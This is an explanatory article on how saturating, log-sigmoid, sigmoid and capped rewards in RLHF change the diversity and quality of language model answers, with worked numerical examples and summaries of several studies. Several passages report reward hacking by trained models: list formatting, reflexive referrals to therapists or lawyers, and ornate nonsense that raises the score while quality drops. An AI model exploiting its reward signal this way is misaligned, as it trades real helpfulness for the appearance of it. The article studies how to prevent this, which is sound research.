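# Saturating and thresholded rewards for open-ended prompts: how capping or flattening reward scores affects the variety and quality of language model answers

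## How reward scores reshape a model's answers, and what "good enough" would change

Saturating and thresholded rewards score a language model's answers during training. Like ordinary rewards, they rise as answers improve, but they flatten out or stop rising once an answer is good enough. They matter most for open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, a name or some advice, where many different answers would work. Training with an ordinary reward tends to narrow the range of answers to these prompts. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked a preference-trained model 100 times for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. The model often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. If the reward scored every good story alike, training would be less likely to favour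 one of them.

### From human judgements to a score

The usual way to train a model on human taste is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established this method, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can train on correctness directly. Style and other preferences that are hard to quantify still need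 a learned score.

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a prompt and answer. For each pair of answers, training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. A gap of 0 between the two scores means judgements are evenly split. A gap of 1 means that 73% of judgements favour the higher-scoring answer, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 4 means 98%.

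The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score on a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that this shift can differ from prompt to prompt and can't be determined from the comparison data. A score of 3 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. This doesn't affect training on raw scores, where a constant shift also cancels out. But a rule that flattens or caps scores must do so at a fixed point, so each prompt needs a reference score that marks what counts as good enough.

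### The penalty and the distribution it leads to

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if training simply maximised the average score, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or on the tied winners if there are several. This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly, so a better reward model would not prevent it. Korbak and colleagues argue that the full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where one best version might seem enough, because it carries the model's uncertainty and allows better ways of picking an output than taking the likeliest one. One best version is even less likely to be enough when the user asks for a story.

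Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of new probability divided by base probability. The quantity to maximise is

average score − beta × KL(new model, base model)

where beta is the weight of the penalty. A larger beta keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller beta lets the score count for more. This problem has an exact solution:

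new probability = base probability × exp(score / beta) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and exp(score / beta) as the evidence.

The reason for the exponential is easiest to see in a numerical example. In this one, the prompt asks for a short poem about the sea, and the possible answers fall into five kinds. A to D are approaches that readers would accept, and E misses the request. An answer is acceptable if it scores at least 1. The table includes the probability that the base model gives each kind, and the formula gives the other values.

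| Kind of answer | Score | Base model | beta = 1 | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| C | 4 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| E | −2 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average score | | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

At beta = 0.5, the model reaches its optimum when every kind of answer has the same score after subtracting beta times the natural logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed. C became 7.8 times as likely, which gives 4 − 0.5 × 2.05 ≈ 2.97. B's probability barely changed, which gives 3 − 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 2.97. A fell to a seventh of its base probability, which gives 2 + 0.5 × 1.95 ≈ 2.97. The figure is the same for all five kinds, so moving a little probability from one to another gains nothing. Putting all the probability on C would give a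 score of 4 and a penalty of 1.15, leaving only 2.85. The penalty therefore preserves some spread, but not much.

At beta = 0.5, raising the score removes E, which made up 40% of the base model's answers and which anyone would want gone. Raising the score also changes the mix of acceptable answers, which is harder to defend. A was the most common of these and is now rare, while C has gone from 10% of all answers to nearly 80%.

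### Equal steps at every level of quality

The rearrangement happens because the formula multiplies the base odds between any two answers by exp(score gap / beta), so a gain among good answers counts as much as an equal gain among poor ones. At beta = 0.5, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4, whether the score goes from −2 (bad) to −1 (slightly less bad) or from 3 to 4 (both fine).

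Wang and colleagues consider two candidate answers that beat an already good reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice a difference between the candidates, but their Bradley-Terry scores are about 2.3 points apart. Even with beta at 1, the aligned model therefore raises the odds of the slightly better one tenfold, and at beta = 0.5 the factor would be about a hundred. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart. If it can't, training makes a large shift in response to noise. Their remedy is to pass the score, measured from the reference, through a log-sigmoid function, which is close to a straight line below the reference and nearly flat well above it.

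Slocum and colleagues work out the consequence for people who disagree. Suppose a share p of raters prefers one answer and the rest prefer another. Their proposition is that the optimal model gives an answer a probability proportional to its base probability times the share preferring it, raised to the power 1/beta. The proof takes two steps:

1. The reward model's training loss is smallest when its predictions match the raters, so the fitted score gap is exactly the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p).
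2. The optimum multiplies base odds by the exponential of that gap divided by beta, which is the same as raising the raters' odds to the power 1/beta.

With an 80/20 split, equal base probabilities and beta = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to the tenth power, or roughly a million to one, so the majority answer appears 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of beta at 0.01 to 0.1, which means powers between 10 and 100. The example's beta of 0.5 is therefore mild, and its column for 0.1 is closer to practice. In that column, C almost completely displaces B, even though only 73% of judgements would favour C over B.

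The same arithmetic applies when no one has a strong preference. If raters are nearly indifferent between two synonyms, the fitted scores will be nearly equal, but a large enough power will still make the model use the slightly preferred word almost every time. The proposition extends to many answers as long as a single set of scores can describe all the preferences, which excludes circular preferences, where people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

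Amplifying the majority preference is sometimes justified. Slocum and colleagues note that raters in one widely used preference dataset disagree with each other 37% of the time, and that much of this is probably random error. If so, a sharper distribution reduces the noise, as a majority vote would. The case for sharpening is poor when raters disagree because they like different things. This happens often with open-ended prompts, and the score alone does not distinguish it from rater error.

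Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving variety in a model's answers, whereas Slocum and colleagues blame the same penalty for reducing it. Without any penalty, variety would vanish altogether, so the objection makes more sense as one to how the penalty combines two preferences, one for spread-out answers and one for answers the base model finds likely. A single coefficient, beta, sets the strength of both. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two terms with separate weights, so that developers can ask for more variety without tying the model more closely to the base model. Their method leaves the reward scores unchanged, whereas flattening the reward changes the scores themselves.

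### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon argued in a 1956 paper that living things adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimise. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes a satisficer as someone who searches through the options with an aspiration level in mind, takes one that meets it, and may lower the level if nothing does. Simon's simplest version gives every option one of two values, satisfactory or unsatisfactory. He defended it partly as an approximation of a value that grows with quality but with steeply diminishing returns. Language model training has counterparts to both versions, since a pass-or-fail reward has two values and a log-sigmoid has diminishing returns.

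Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when a chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, but can do very well when no one can work out the best action. Training on a reward model resembles both cases, because the score can be maximised but stands in for human judgement, with unknown errors. Much of the argument over flat rewards is therefore about how far to trust the score above the reference. If the reward model ranks good answers correctly, ignoring the difference between B and C discards useful information. If its ranking of those answers is mostly noise, little is lost, and the model has less to gain from reward hacking, that is, from raising the score by exploiting its errors.

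Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, apply Simon's idea to image generators. They set a minimum reward for every image in a batch, and once an image clears it, extra reward adds nothing. They compare this with steering methods that aim at the same exponential reweighting as RLHF. One such method repeatedly copies promising candidates while the images are forming, and they prove that as the weight on reward grows without limit, every copy is of the top-scoring candidate. On a prompt about two colliding viruses, the steering method returned four nearly identical pictures, the worst scoring 0.66, while their own method returned four visibly different ones, all above the minimum of 1.19. The example clearly illustrates the hoped-for outcome, but it is one chosen prompt, and the method also contains a separate term that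 pushes the images in a batch apart, so we can't tell what the minimum achieves on its own. The method also works while the images are being generated and involves no training.

Simon's searcher needs only one acceptable option and does not care which, but a trained model answers the same prompt for many people, so the spread of its answers matters. Repeatedly drawing answers from the base model and keeping the first acceptable one each time would give A, B, C and D in their base proportions. A pass-or-fail reward ideally produces this same filtered distribution.

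A measure of variety should exclude bad answers. When Slocum and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes each word choice more random, the distance between answers in an embedding space kept growing even as the text became nonsense. The base model in the example has a similar problem. The effective number of answers, the exponential of the entropy, is how many equally likely answers would be as varied as a given distribution. For the base model it is 4.0, but part of that comes from E, which is unacceptable. To measure variety among acceptable answers only, we can drop the unacceptable ones, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculate the effective number again. The result is 3.3 out of a possible 4 for the base model, and after training on raw scores it is 2.0 at beta = 0.5 and 1.0 at beta = 0.1.

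At beta = 1 the effective number is still 3.3, although C has risen from a sixth of the acceptable answers to nearly half. The effective number can therefore stay the same while the most common answer changes. A large enough beta can also keep variety without any flattening, though it lets through a few more bad answers (E keeps about 0.5%, against 0.002% at beta = 0.5). A flat reward has to be compared with both this option and raw scores at a small beta.

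A flat reward may not spread a model's probability over the acceptable answers in practice, because the formula gives the optimum and training may not reach it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to approximate the right one, and a flattened reward could fix the target without improving the approximation. Flattening may also lower quality. Raw scores at beta = 0.5 raise the average score from 0.8 to 3.7, and part of that gain comes from preferring C to A. Giving up that preference for variety assumes that a two-point difference between acceptable answers matters less to readers than the reward model implies.

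## The log-sigmoid transform of centred rewards

Wang and colleagues presented a log-sigmoid transform at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. With the reference at 1, it shrinks the two-point gap between A and C in the sea-poem example to about a quarter of a point. Many functions would compress high scores, but the log-sigmoid is better justified than most because it follows from a definition of a "good" answer. Once developers accept that definition, it is the only function that fits the KL-penalised objective.

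### From a definition of "good" to a reward

Suppose a judge could mark every possible answer to a prompt as good or not good. Wang and colleagues aim for a model that answers as the base model would, given that the judge marks the answer as good. Bayes' rule turns this into a formula:

target probability = base probability × P(good) / constant

P(good) is the probability that the judge marks that answer as good, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising P(good) to the power 1/beta controls how far the target departs from the base model.

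The KL-penalised optimum has the same form. For any reward u, it is the base probability times exp(u / beta), divided by a constant. The two formulas agree for every answer if exp(u) equals P(good), so the reward that leads to the target is

u = log P(good)

Adding a constant to u would make no difference, but any other change would lead to a different target.

The remaining task is to get P(good) from a reward model. This would be easy if people had labelled single answers as good or bad, because a score fitted to such labels is already the log-odds that an answer is good, and u would be log σ(r). Comparisons between pairs don't provide this, since each prompt's scores can carry an arbitrary shift. Wang and colleagues therefore call an answer good if the judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference as σ(r − reference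 score), and the arbitrary shift cancels because both scores contain it. The result is

u = log σ(r − reference score)

Goodness is a matter of degree under this definition. Answer A in the example scores one point above the reference and beats it in 73% of judgements, so its P(good) is 0.73. When 1/beta is a whole number, P(good) raised to that power is the probability that this many independent judges would all prefer the answer to the reference. The number of judges is one at beta = 1, two at 0.5 and ten at 0.1. Although most individual judges would prefer both A and C to the reference, the probability that ten judges would all do so is only 4% for A, compared with 62% for C.

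The derivation also assumes that users see a single answer drawn from the trained model. Developers sometimes add a step, such as drawing several answers and returning the highest-scoring one. *InfAlign* (2024) shows that the best reward transform then depends on that step as well as on the base model and the reward model, so the log-sigmoid is the right choice only for plain sampling.

### What the curve does to good and bad answers

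The slope of the log-sigmoid is how much an extra point of raw score adds to the transformed reward. At z points above the reference, the slope is 1 − σ(z), which is also the probability that a judge would still prefer the reference answer. Three points below the reference, the slope is 0.95, so the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw score. The slope falls to 0.5 at the reference, 0.27 one point above, 0.12 two points above and 0.05 three points above. The transformed reward can approach 0 but never exceed it, and it has no lower limit.

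In Wang and colleagues' example, two nearly equal answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At beta = 1, raw scores multiply the odds of the slightly better answer by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by only 0.999 / 0.99, or about 1.01. For two poor answers that beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time, the raw and transformed rewards both multiply the odds of the less bad one by about 10. The transform thus keeps almost all of the pressure to move away from bad answers.

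The next table applies the transform to the sea-poem example, using the exact formula with the reference at 1. As before, the last row counts only acceptable answers.

| Kind of answer | Score minus reference | Beats the reference | Transformed reward | Base model | beta = 0.5 | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
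| C | 3 | 95% | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| D | 1.5 | 82% | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| E | −3 | 5% | −3.05 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average raw score | | | | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Effective number of answers | | | | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

At beta = 0.5 the transform works as intended. E nearly disappears, A remains the most common acceptable answer, and the odds of C against A rise by a factor of 1.7, compared with 55 under raw scores. The effective number of answers is slightly higher than the base model's, because the transform moves a little probability to B and C, which the base model gives less often than A. However, the average score is 2.8 instead of 3.7.

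The columns to the right are less reassuring, because the curve still slopes slightly above the reference and a small beta magnifies that slope. An answer exactly at the reference has a P(good) of one half, so no answer can gain more than a factor of 2^(1/beta) over it. That limit is 4 at beta = 0.5 but about 1,000 at beta = 0.1. At beta = 0.05, C makes up nearly three quarters of the answers.

At the same beta, the transform preserves far more variety than raw scores. At beta = 0.1, the effective number is 3.0 with the transform and 1.0 with raw scores. But developers often compare methods at the same KL divergence from the base model, which requires a smaller beta for the transformed reward. Raw scores at beta = 0.5 give a divergence of 1.51, and the transformed reward at beta = 0.05 gives 1.53. The two distributions are then almost the same, with C at 78% under raw scores and 74% under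 the transform, and an effective number of 2.0 for both. On this one prompt, nearly all of the variety that the transform appears to add comes from staying closer to the base model.

Across many prompts, the transform can still help at equal average divergence. Raw scores reward a given gain equally on every prompt, whereas the transformed reward can rise only a little where the base model already answers well. Training therefore stays close to the base model on those prompts and can move further from it on prompts where the answers are poor.

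### Where to put the reference

The reference score determines which answers fall on the steep part of the curve. Wang and colleagues recommend a score that represents a good answer, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. Setting the reference too low or too high defeats the purpose. If the reference in the example drops to −2, E's score, the optimum at beta = 0.5 still gives E 15% of the probability. If the reference is far above every answer, the curve is close to a straight line across their scores, and training behaves as it does with raw scores.

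Wang and colleagues sampled variations of "I can't answer that" and used their scores as the standard for harmlessness, because a generic refusal is harmless. A refusal is no use as a standard of helpfulness, so for that they drew 64 answers to each prompt from the base model, scored them, and aimed for the 85th percentile, the score that only 15% of the base model's answers exceed.

They estimated the percentile with two models rather than reading it directly from the 64 scores. They assumed that the scores on each prompt follow a normal distribution, and trained one model to predict its mean from the prompt and another to predict its standard deviation. The reference is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the predicted standard deviation. A multiple of 0.7 gives roughly the 75th percentile, and about 1.04 gives the 85th. Developers can therefore try any percentile with the same two models.

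The 85th percentile is a high reference. In the example, the base model's scores have a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 2.3, so the formula puts the reference near 3.2, above every kind of answer except C. With that reference and beta at 0.5, C rises to 48% of answers and A falls to 16%. The effective number is still 3.2, so much of the variety remains, but A has gone from the most common acceptable answer to a minor one. Someone who cares mainly about variety would set the reference where answers become acceptable, which is 1 in this example, and would raise it only to get as much quality as the reward model can reliably deliver. Wang and colleagues chose their default with quality in mind.

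The scale of the scores matters too, because a sigmoid is nearly flat beyond about three points from the reference. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied rewards that add up an AI judge's scores on a checklist of criteria. Each score was the log-odds of the judge answering "yes" rather than "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, answers that met a criterion scored on average about 22 points higher than answers that did not. Mainly because of this scale, a fixed sigmoid turned nearly every score into 0 or 1, and the average gap after the sigmoid (0.7071) was almost identical to the gap after a plain yes-or-no cut (0.7068). Fan and colleagues got better results by using each group of candidate answers to estimate the levels at which to cut off high and low scores. However, the fixed sigmoid reduced ranking accuracy only slightly on their main dataset,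 from 75.3% of groups ranked entirely correctly with the untouched scores to 74.6%.

### Adding transformed rewards as a logical AND

Developers usually want several things from an answer at once. The common approach trains a separate reward model for each property and takes a weighted sum of the scores, which lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on another. Wang and colleagues ask instead for answers that are good on every property. If the verdicts on each property are independent, the probability that an answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

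u = log σ(r₁ − reference₁) + log σ(r₂ − reference₂) + …

Developers can therefore transform each score and simply add the results.

In their illustration, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Another beats it 99% of the time on one property but only 45% on the other. The raw scores, measured relative to the references, add up to 4.39 for both answers, so training on them at beta = 1 does not change the base model's odds between the two. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed sum raises the odds of the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. A very high score on one property cannot make up for a failure on the other, because no property can contribute more than 0.

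Later work on checklist rewards describes the problem that this rule avoids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, under a weighted sum, a model can recover the reward lost on a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It considers grouping criteria that must all hold, a strict form of AND. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a single total can give the same score to answers with very different strengths and weaknesses. Optimisation can then exploit the easy properties while the signal from the harder ones weakens.

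The independence assumption requires only that, for a given prompt and answer, the verdict on one property carries no information about the verdict on the other. Helpful answers may well be less harmless on average, which the assumption allows. But it fails if the judges who find an answer rude are also the ones who find it unhelpful, and the product then underestimates the chance that an answer passes both tests. An answer that passes each test 90% of the time would pass both 81% of the time if the verdicts were independent, and 90% of the time if they always coincided.

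The assumption fits long checklists even less well, because some criteria make sense only when others are met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Credit for using evidence should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply mainly when the answer contains clinical advice. The paper represents these dependencies as a graph and reduces a criterion's contribution when the criteria it depends on have probably failed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this reward averaged 72.6 over three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a plain weighted sum and 64.0 for a strict rule that cancelled dependent criteria outright. The paper did not test the log-sigmoid sum, which is softer than the strict rule, but the result suggests that all-or-nothing conditions are risky when the judge of each criterion makes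 mistakes.

### What happened in training

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's public preference data, which has about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They used half of each set to train the reward models, which were T5 networks with 220 million parameters, and the other half for reinforcement learning. The language model was PaLM-2-XXS, the smallest in a Google family, fine-tuned on the preferred answers from the helpfulness data. They trained it for 20,000 steps per run with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and repeated the training at 6 to 14 values of beta, depending on the task and the reward.

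Two evaluators compared the trained models with the base model. One was a larger T5 reward model not used in training. On the helpfulness task, it counted an answer as a win if the answer scored above the 85th percentile of the base model's answers, and on the harmlessness task the threshold was the 95th percentile. The other was a mid-sized PaLM 2 model, which was given each pair of answers in both orders and decided by majority vote over repeated samples. On both evaluators, and at every level of divergence from the base model, models trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw score. The larger T5 model was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller one, so it would probably miss errors that come from the data, though the PaLM 2 verdicts partly make up for this.

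The transform also narrowed the spread of scores. In pairs of models matched for divergence, the model trained on the transformed reward gave fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. This fits the argument that the transform shifts effort from improving good answers to improving poor ones. Very high scores are also the most likely to reflect reward hacking. In the appendix, a direct comparison of the two T5 models' scores shows that the transform reduced over-optimisation most among high-scoring answers.

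Wang and colleagues also looked for specific habits that exploit the reward. Models trained on raw helpfulness scores tended to format their answers as lists, and models trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much less common with the transformed reward. Wang and colleagues found the second habit by running topic modelling, which groups texts by the words they share, on answers from a raw-score model that had moved far from the base model. They then counted answers containing words such as "therapist", "counselor" and "police".

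Their ablation tested each half of the transform separately on helpfulness and found that the gain comes from using both together. Subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid gave the same results as raw scores, as the theory predicts, since subtracting the same number from every answer to a prompt cannot change the optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference, which amounts to using a reference of 0 on every prompt, gave worse results than raw scores. On prompts whose scores run high, the reward then saturates before the answers are any good, and on prompts whose scores run low, it stays close to linear.

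For the combined task, Wang and colleagues compared the transformed sum with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9. An answer won if it beat the base model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the sums with PPO and with best-of-k sampling, which draws up to 191 answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest combined reward. Best-of-k involves no training, and an increasing transform of a single score would not change the ranking of the answers, so any advantage there must come from how the two scores combine. The transformed sum did better in best-of-k, which supports the AND argument, and its answers had more balanced scores. In PPO it also did better close to the base model, where there is little reward hacking, and much better further away, where the raw-score baseline got worse.

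None of these experiments, in the main results or the appendices, measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. The closest evidence is a remark, in the description of the search for tricks, that models trained for harmlessness begin to give similar answers to different questions as they move away from the base model. A narrower spread of scores doesn't show that answers are less varied, because four quite different poems can all score 3.

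The settings also make it hard to assume that variety improved. To reach the same divergence, Wang and colleagues gave the transformed reward a much smaller beta. For helpfulness, the values calculated from their tables are between about 0.02 and 0.14, against 0.09 and 0.29 for raw scores. At the lower end, the sea-poem example with its reference at 1 would put 97% of the probability on C. This figure is not a forecast, because real prompts have far more than five kinds of answer and training may stop well short of the optimum. But it means that the higher win rates, which come from comparisons at equal divergence, are not evidence that the transform kept more of the acceptable answers in use.

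### Later uses and tests

The logarithm of a judge's probability has reappeared as a reward in newer training methods. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) has a teacher model estimate the probability that a student model's answer would fool it, and uses the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The estimate comes from the teacher's log-probabilities for the labels 1 and 0, so the reward is the log-sigmoid of the difference between them. This corresponds to the simpler case in Wang and colleagues' derivation, which uses single verdicts instead of comparisons and needs no reference. The logarithm gave the most improvement of the several functions of this probability in the study. Training used GRPO, which compares a group of sampled answers to the same prompt, here four, and rescales the rewards within each group. This rescaling can undo much of the flattening.

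Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a curve from economics, where each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The transformed reward grows logarithmically above a threshold and falls linearly below it, with an adjustable slope. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. A larger Gemma model then compared answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way with answers from one trained on the sum of the two raw scores. Counting ties as half, it preferred the transformed version in 61% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

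Their ablation tested the two parts of the curve separately. Without the flattening above the threshold, the preference rates were 57% for harmlessness and 59% for helpfulness, so flattening made answers a little more harmless but somewhat less helpful. Without the steeper slope below the threshold, helpfulness dropped to 27% because the model dodged questions. Most of the benefit came from penalising bad answers more heavily. The ablation is only a weak test of the log-sigmoid, because their curve is logarithmic above the threshold and flattens much more slowly. Three points above the threshold, its slope is still 0.25, compared with 0.05 for the log-sigmoid. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also used a fixed threshold of 0 for every prompt, which they consider more principled and easier to scale than a reference for each prompt. Wang and colleagues had found that a constant reference made results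 worse, though they tested helpfulness and used a different curve.

The most direct independent test of the transform is less favourable. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and used the log-sigmoid of centred scores as a baseline, with the reference at the 85th percentile of a normal distribution fitted to the reference answers' scores. During training, the reward score kept rising while the share of answers that an AI judge preferred to the starting model's fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. After one pass through the data, the model trained with this transform had a length-adjusted win rate of 47.6% against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. The win rate was 0.1% for training on raw scores and 70.8% for training on a plain sigmoid of the centred score, which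 has a floor as well as a ceiling.

The log-sigmoid therefore prevented the collapse in this setting but did not improve on the starting model. The model trained with it gave answers 73% longer than the starting model's. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, however, it scored slightly higher than the starting model, 4.82 against 4.56 out of 10.

The results probably differ from Wang and colleagues' partly because of the weight of the penalty. Fu and colleagues set beta at 0.005, a quarter of the smallest value that Wang and colleagues tried for helpfulness. At that setting the target requires 200 favourable verdicts in a row, and even the small slope that remains far above the reference strongly favours the highest scores. The plain sigmoid's slope is also multiplied by 200, so part of its advantage must have another source. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the limit on the reward's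 size, which steadies the network that PPO trains to predict future reward. They measured quality and length but, like Wang and colleagues, not how much the answers to a single prompt varied.

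## Sigmoid, clipped and rank-based rewards

The plain sigmoid that did well in the test by Fu and colleagues is one of several rewards with a fixed top value. A cap cuts scores off at a limit, and a rank-based reward replaces each score with the answer's rank among other answers. The designs differ in how strongly they penalize bad answers, how much they still favour the best ones, and whether the limit stays the same as the model improves.

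The table applies them to the sea-poem example at beta = 0.5, with the reference at 1 and the cap at 2. The raw and log-sigmoid rows are there for comparison. The logarithmic reward has no upper limit, but it rises more and more slowly. As before, the effective number includes only acceptable answers.

| Reward | Formula for raw score r | A | B | C | D | E | Average raw score | Effective number | Effective number at beta = 0.1 |
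|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | r | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − 1) | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Cap | min(r, 2) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Sigmoid | σ(r − 1) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Logarithmic | log r above 1, 2(r − 1) below | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
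| Percentile | share of base answers scoring r or less | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

### Caps and sigmoids

A to D all score at least 2, so the cap gives them the same reward and they keep their base proportions. E's reward is four points lower, so its share falls to 0.02%. Reducing beta does not change the mix of A to D, because their rewards are equal. Under the log-sigmoid, the reward still rises slightly with the score above the reference, so C comes to dominate as beta falls. The cap has the lowest average score, 2.6, of the designs that remove E.

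A cap needs to be set carefully. If the cap in the example were 3, A and D would fall below it and lose share as fast as they do under raw scores. A would drop to 13% at beta = 0.5, and at 0.1 B and C would make up nearly all the answers. If the cap were 1, the four acceptable kinds would keep their proportions, but E would rise to 0.2% because its score would be closer to theirs.

The sigmoid reward is the probability that a judge would prefer the answer to the reference, so its average is the share of comparisons the model would win. The log-sigmoid is the logarithm of the same probability. Above the reference, the two curves flatten in almost the same way. Three points below it, the sigmoid's slope is 0.045, compared with 0.95 for the log-sigmoid.

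The sigmoid therefore penalizes a very bad answer no more than one lost comparison. E earns 0.05 and an answer ten points worse earns practically 0, so training barely favors E. The log-sigmoid gives the same two answers −3 and −13. Because the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, it can't change the base odds between two answers by more than a factor of exp(1/beta), which is 7.4 at beta = 0.5. E keeps 12% of the probability because the sigmoid cuts its odds against A by a factor of only 3.9, compared with about 240 for the log-sigmoid.

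The floor matters less at the smaller values of beta that developers use. At beta = 0.1 the odds can change by a factor of at most about 22,000, and E falls to 0.02%. Among the acceptable answers, the sigmoid then behaves much like the log-sigmoid, with C at 46% instead of 50%.

### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues call their sigmoid method Preference As Reward, or PAR. It draws M reference answers from the starting model, subtracts each one's score from the score of the new answer, and averages the results of the sigmoid:

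reward = (1/M) × Σ σ(r − reference scoreₘ)

They used ten references by default and found that one worked about as well. Leaving out the reference, so that the reward is σ(r), did much worse.

When references come from the starting model instead of a fixed standard of acceptability, an answer also earns credit for beating or tying with bad references. If the references in the example came from the base model, E would keep 20% of the probability at beta = 0.5, compared with 12% when the reference is fixed at 1. Fu and colleagues had another reason for taking references from the starting model. Training begins from that model, so the centred scores start near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest and the model learns fastest.

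The first of their method's two principles is that the reward should have an upper and a lower limit. In their runs, the win rate against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, fell once the average reward score passed about 6. This happened with raw scores, two kinds of normalisation and the log-sigmoid. A model trained on raw scores answered a request for presentation slides about chips in aerospace with ornate nonsense about "enchanting architectural mosaics". Lowering a hard ceiling on the reward, for instance to min(r, 5), reduced this reward hacking, as did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1.

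The second principle is that the reward should rise quickly, then level off gradually. To test it, Fu and colleagues compared several S-shaped curves. Centred versions won more often than uncentred ones. A curve that was three times as steep and had its midpoint three points above the reference gave lower win rates at first and led to reward hacking later.

They also compared the reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed up to a probability of about 0.8 (1.4 points above the reference), beyond which the win rate dropped suddenly. In the example, B, C and D all score above that level. A model trained to score above it on average has probably begun to exploit the reward model's errors. But win rates are averages over many prompts, so the drop does not show that the reward model ranks B and C wrongly on any particular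 prompt.

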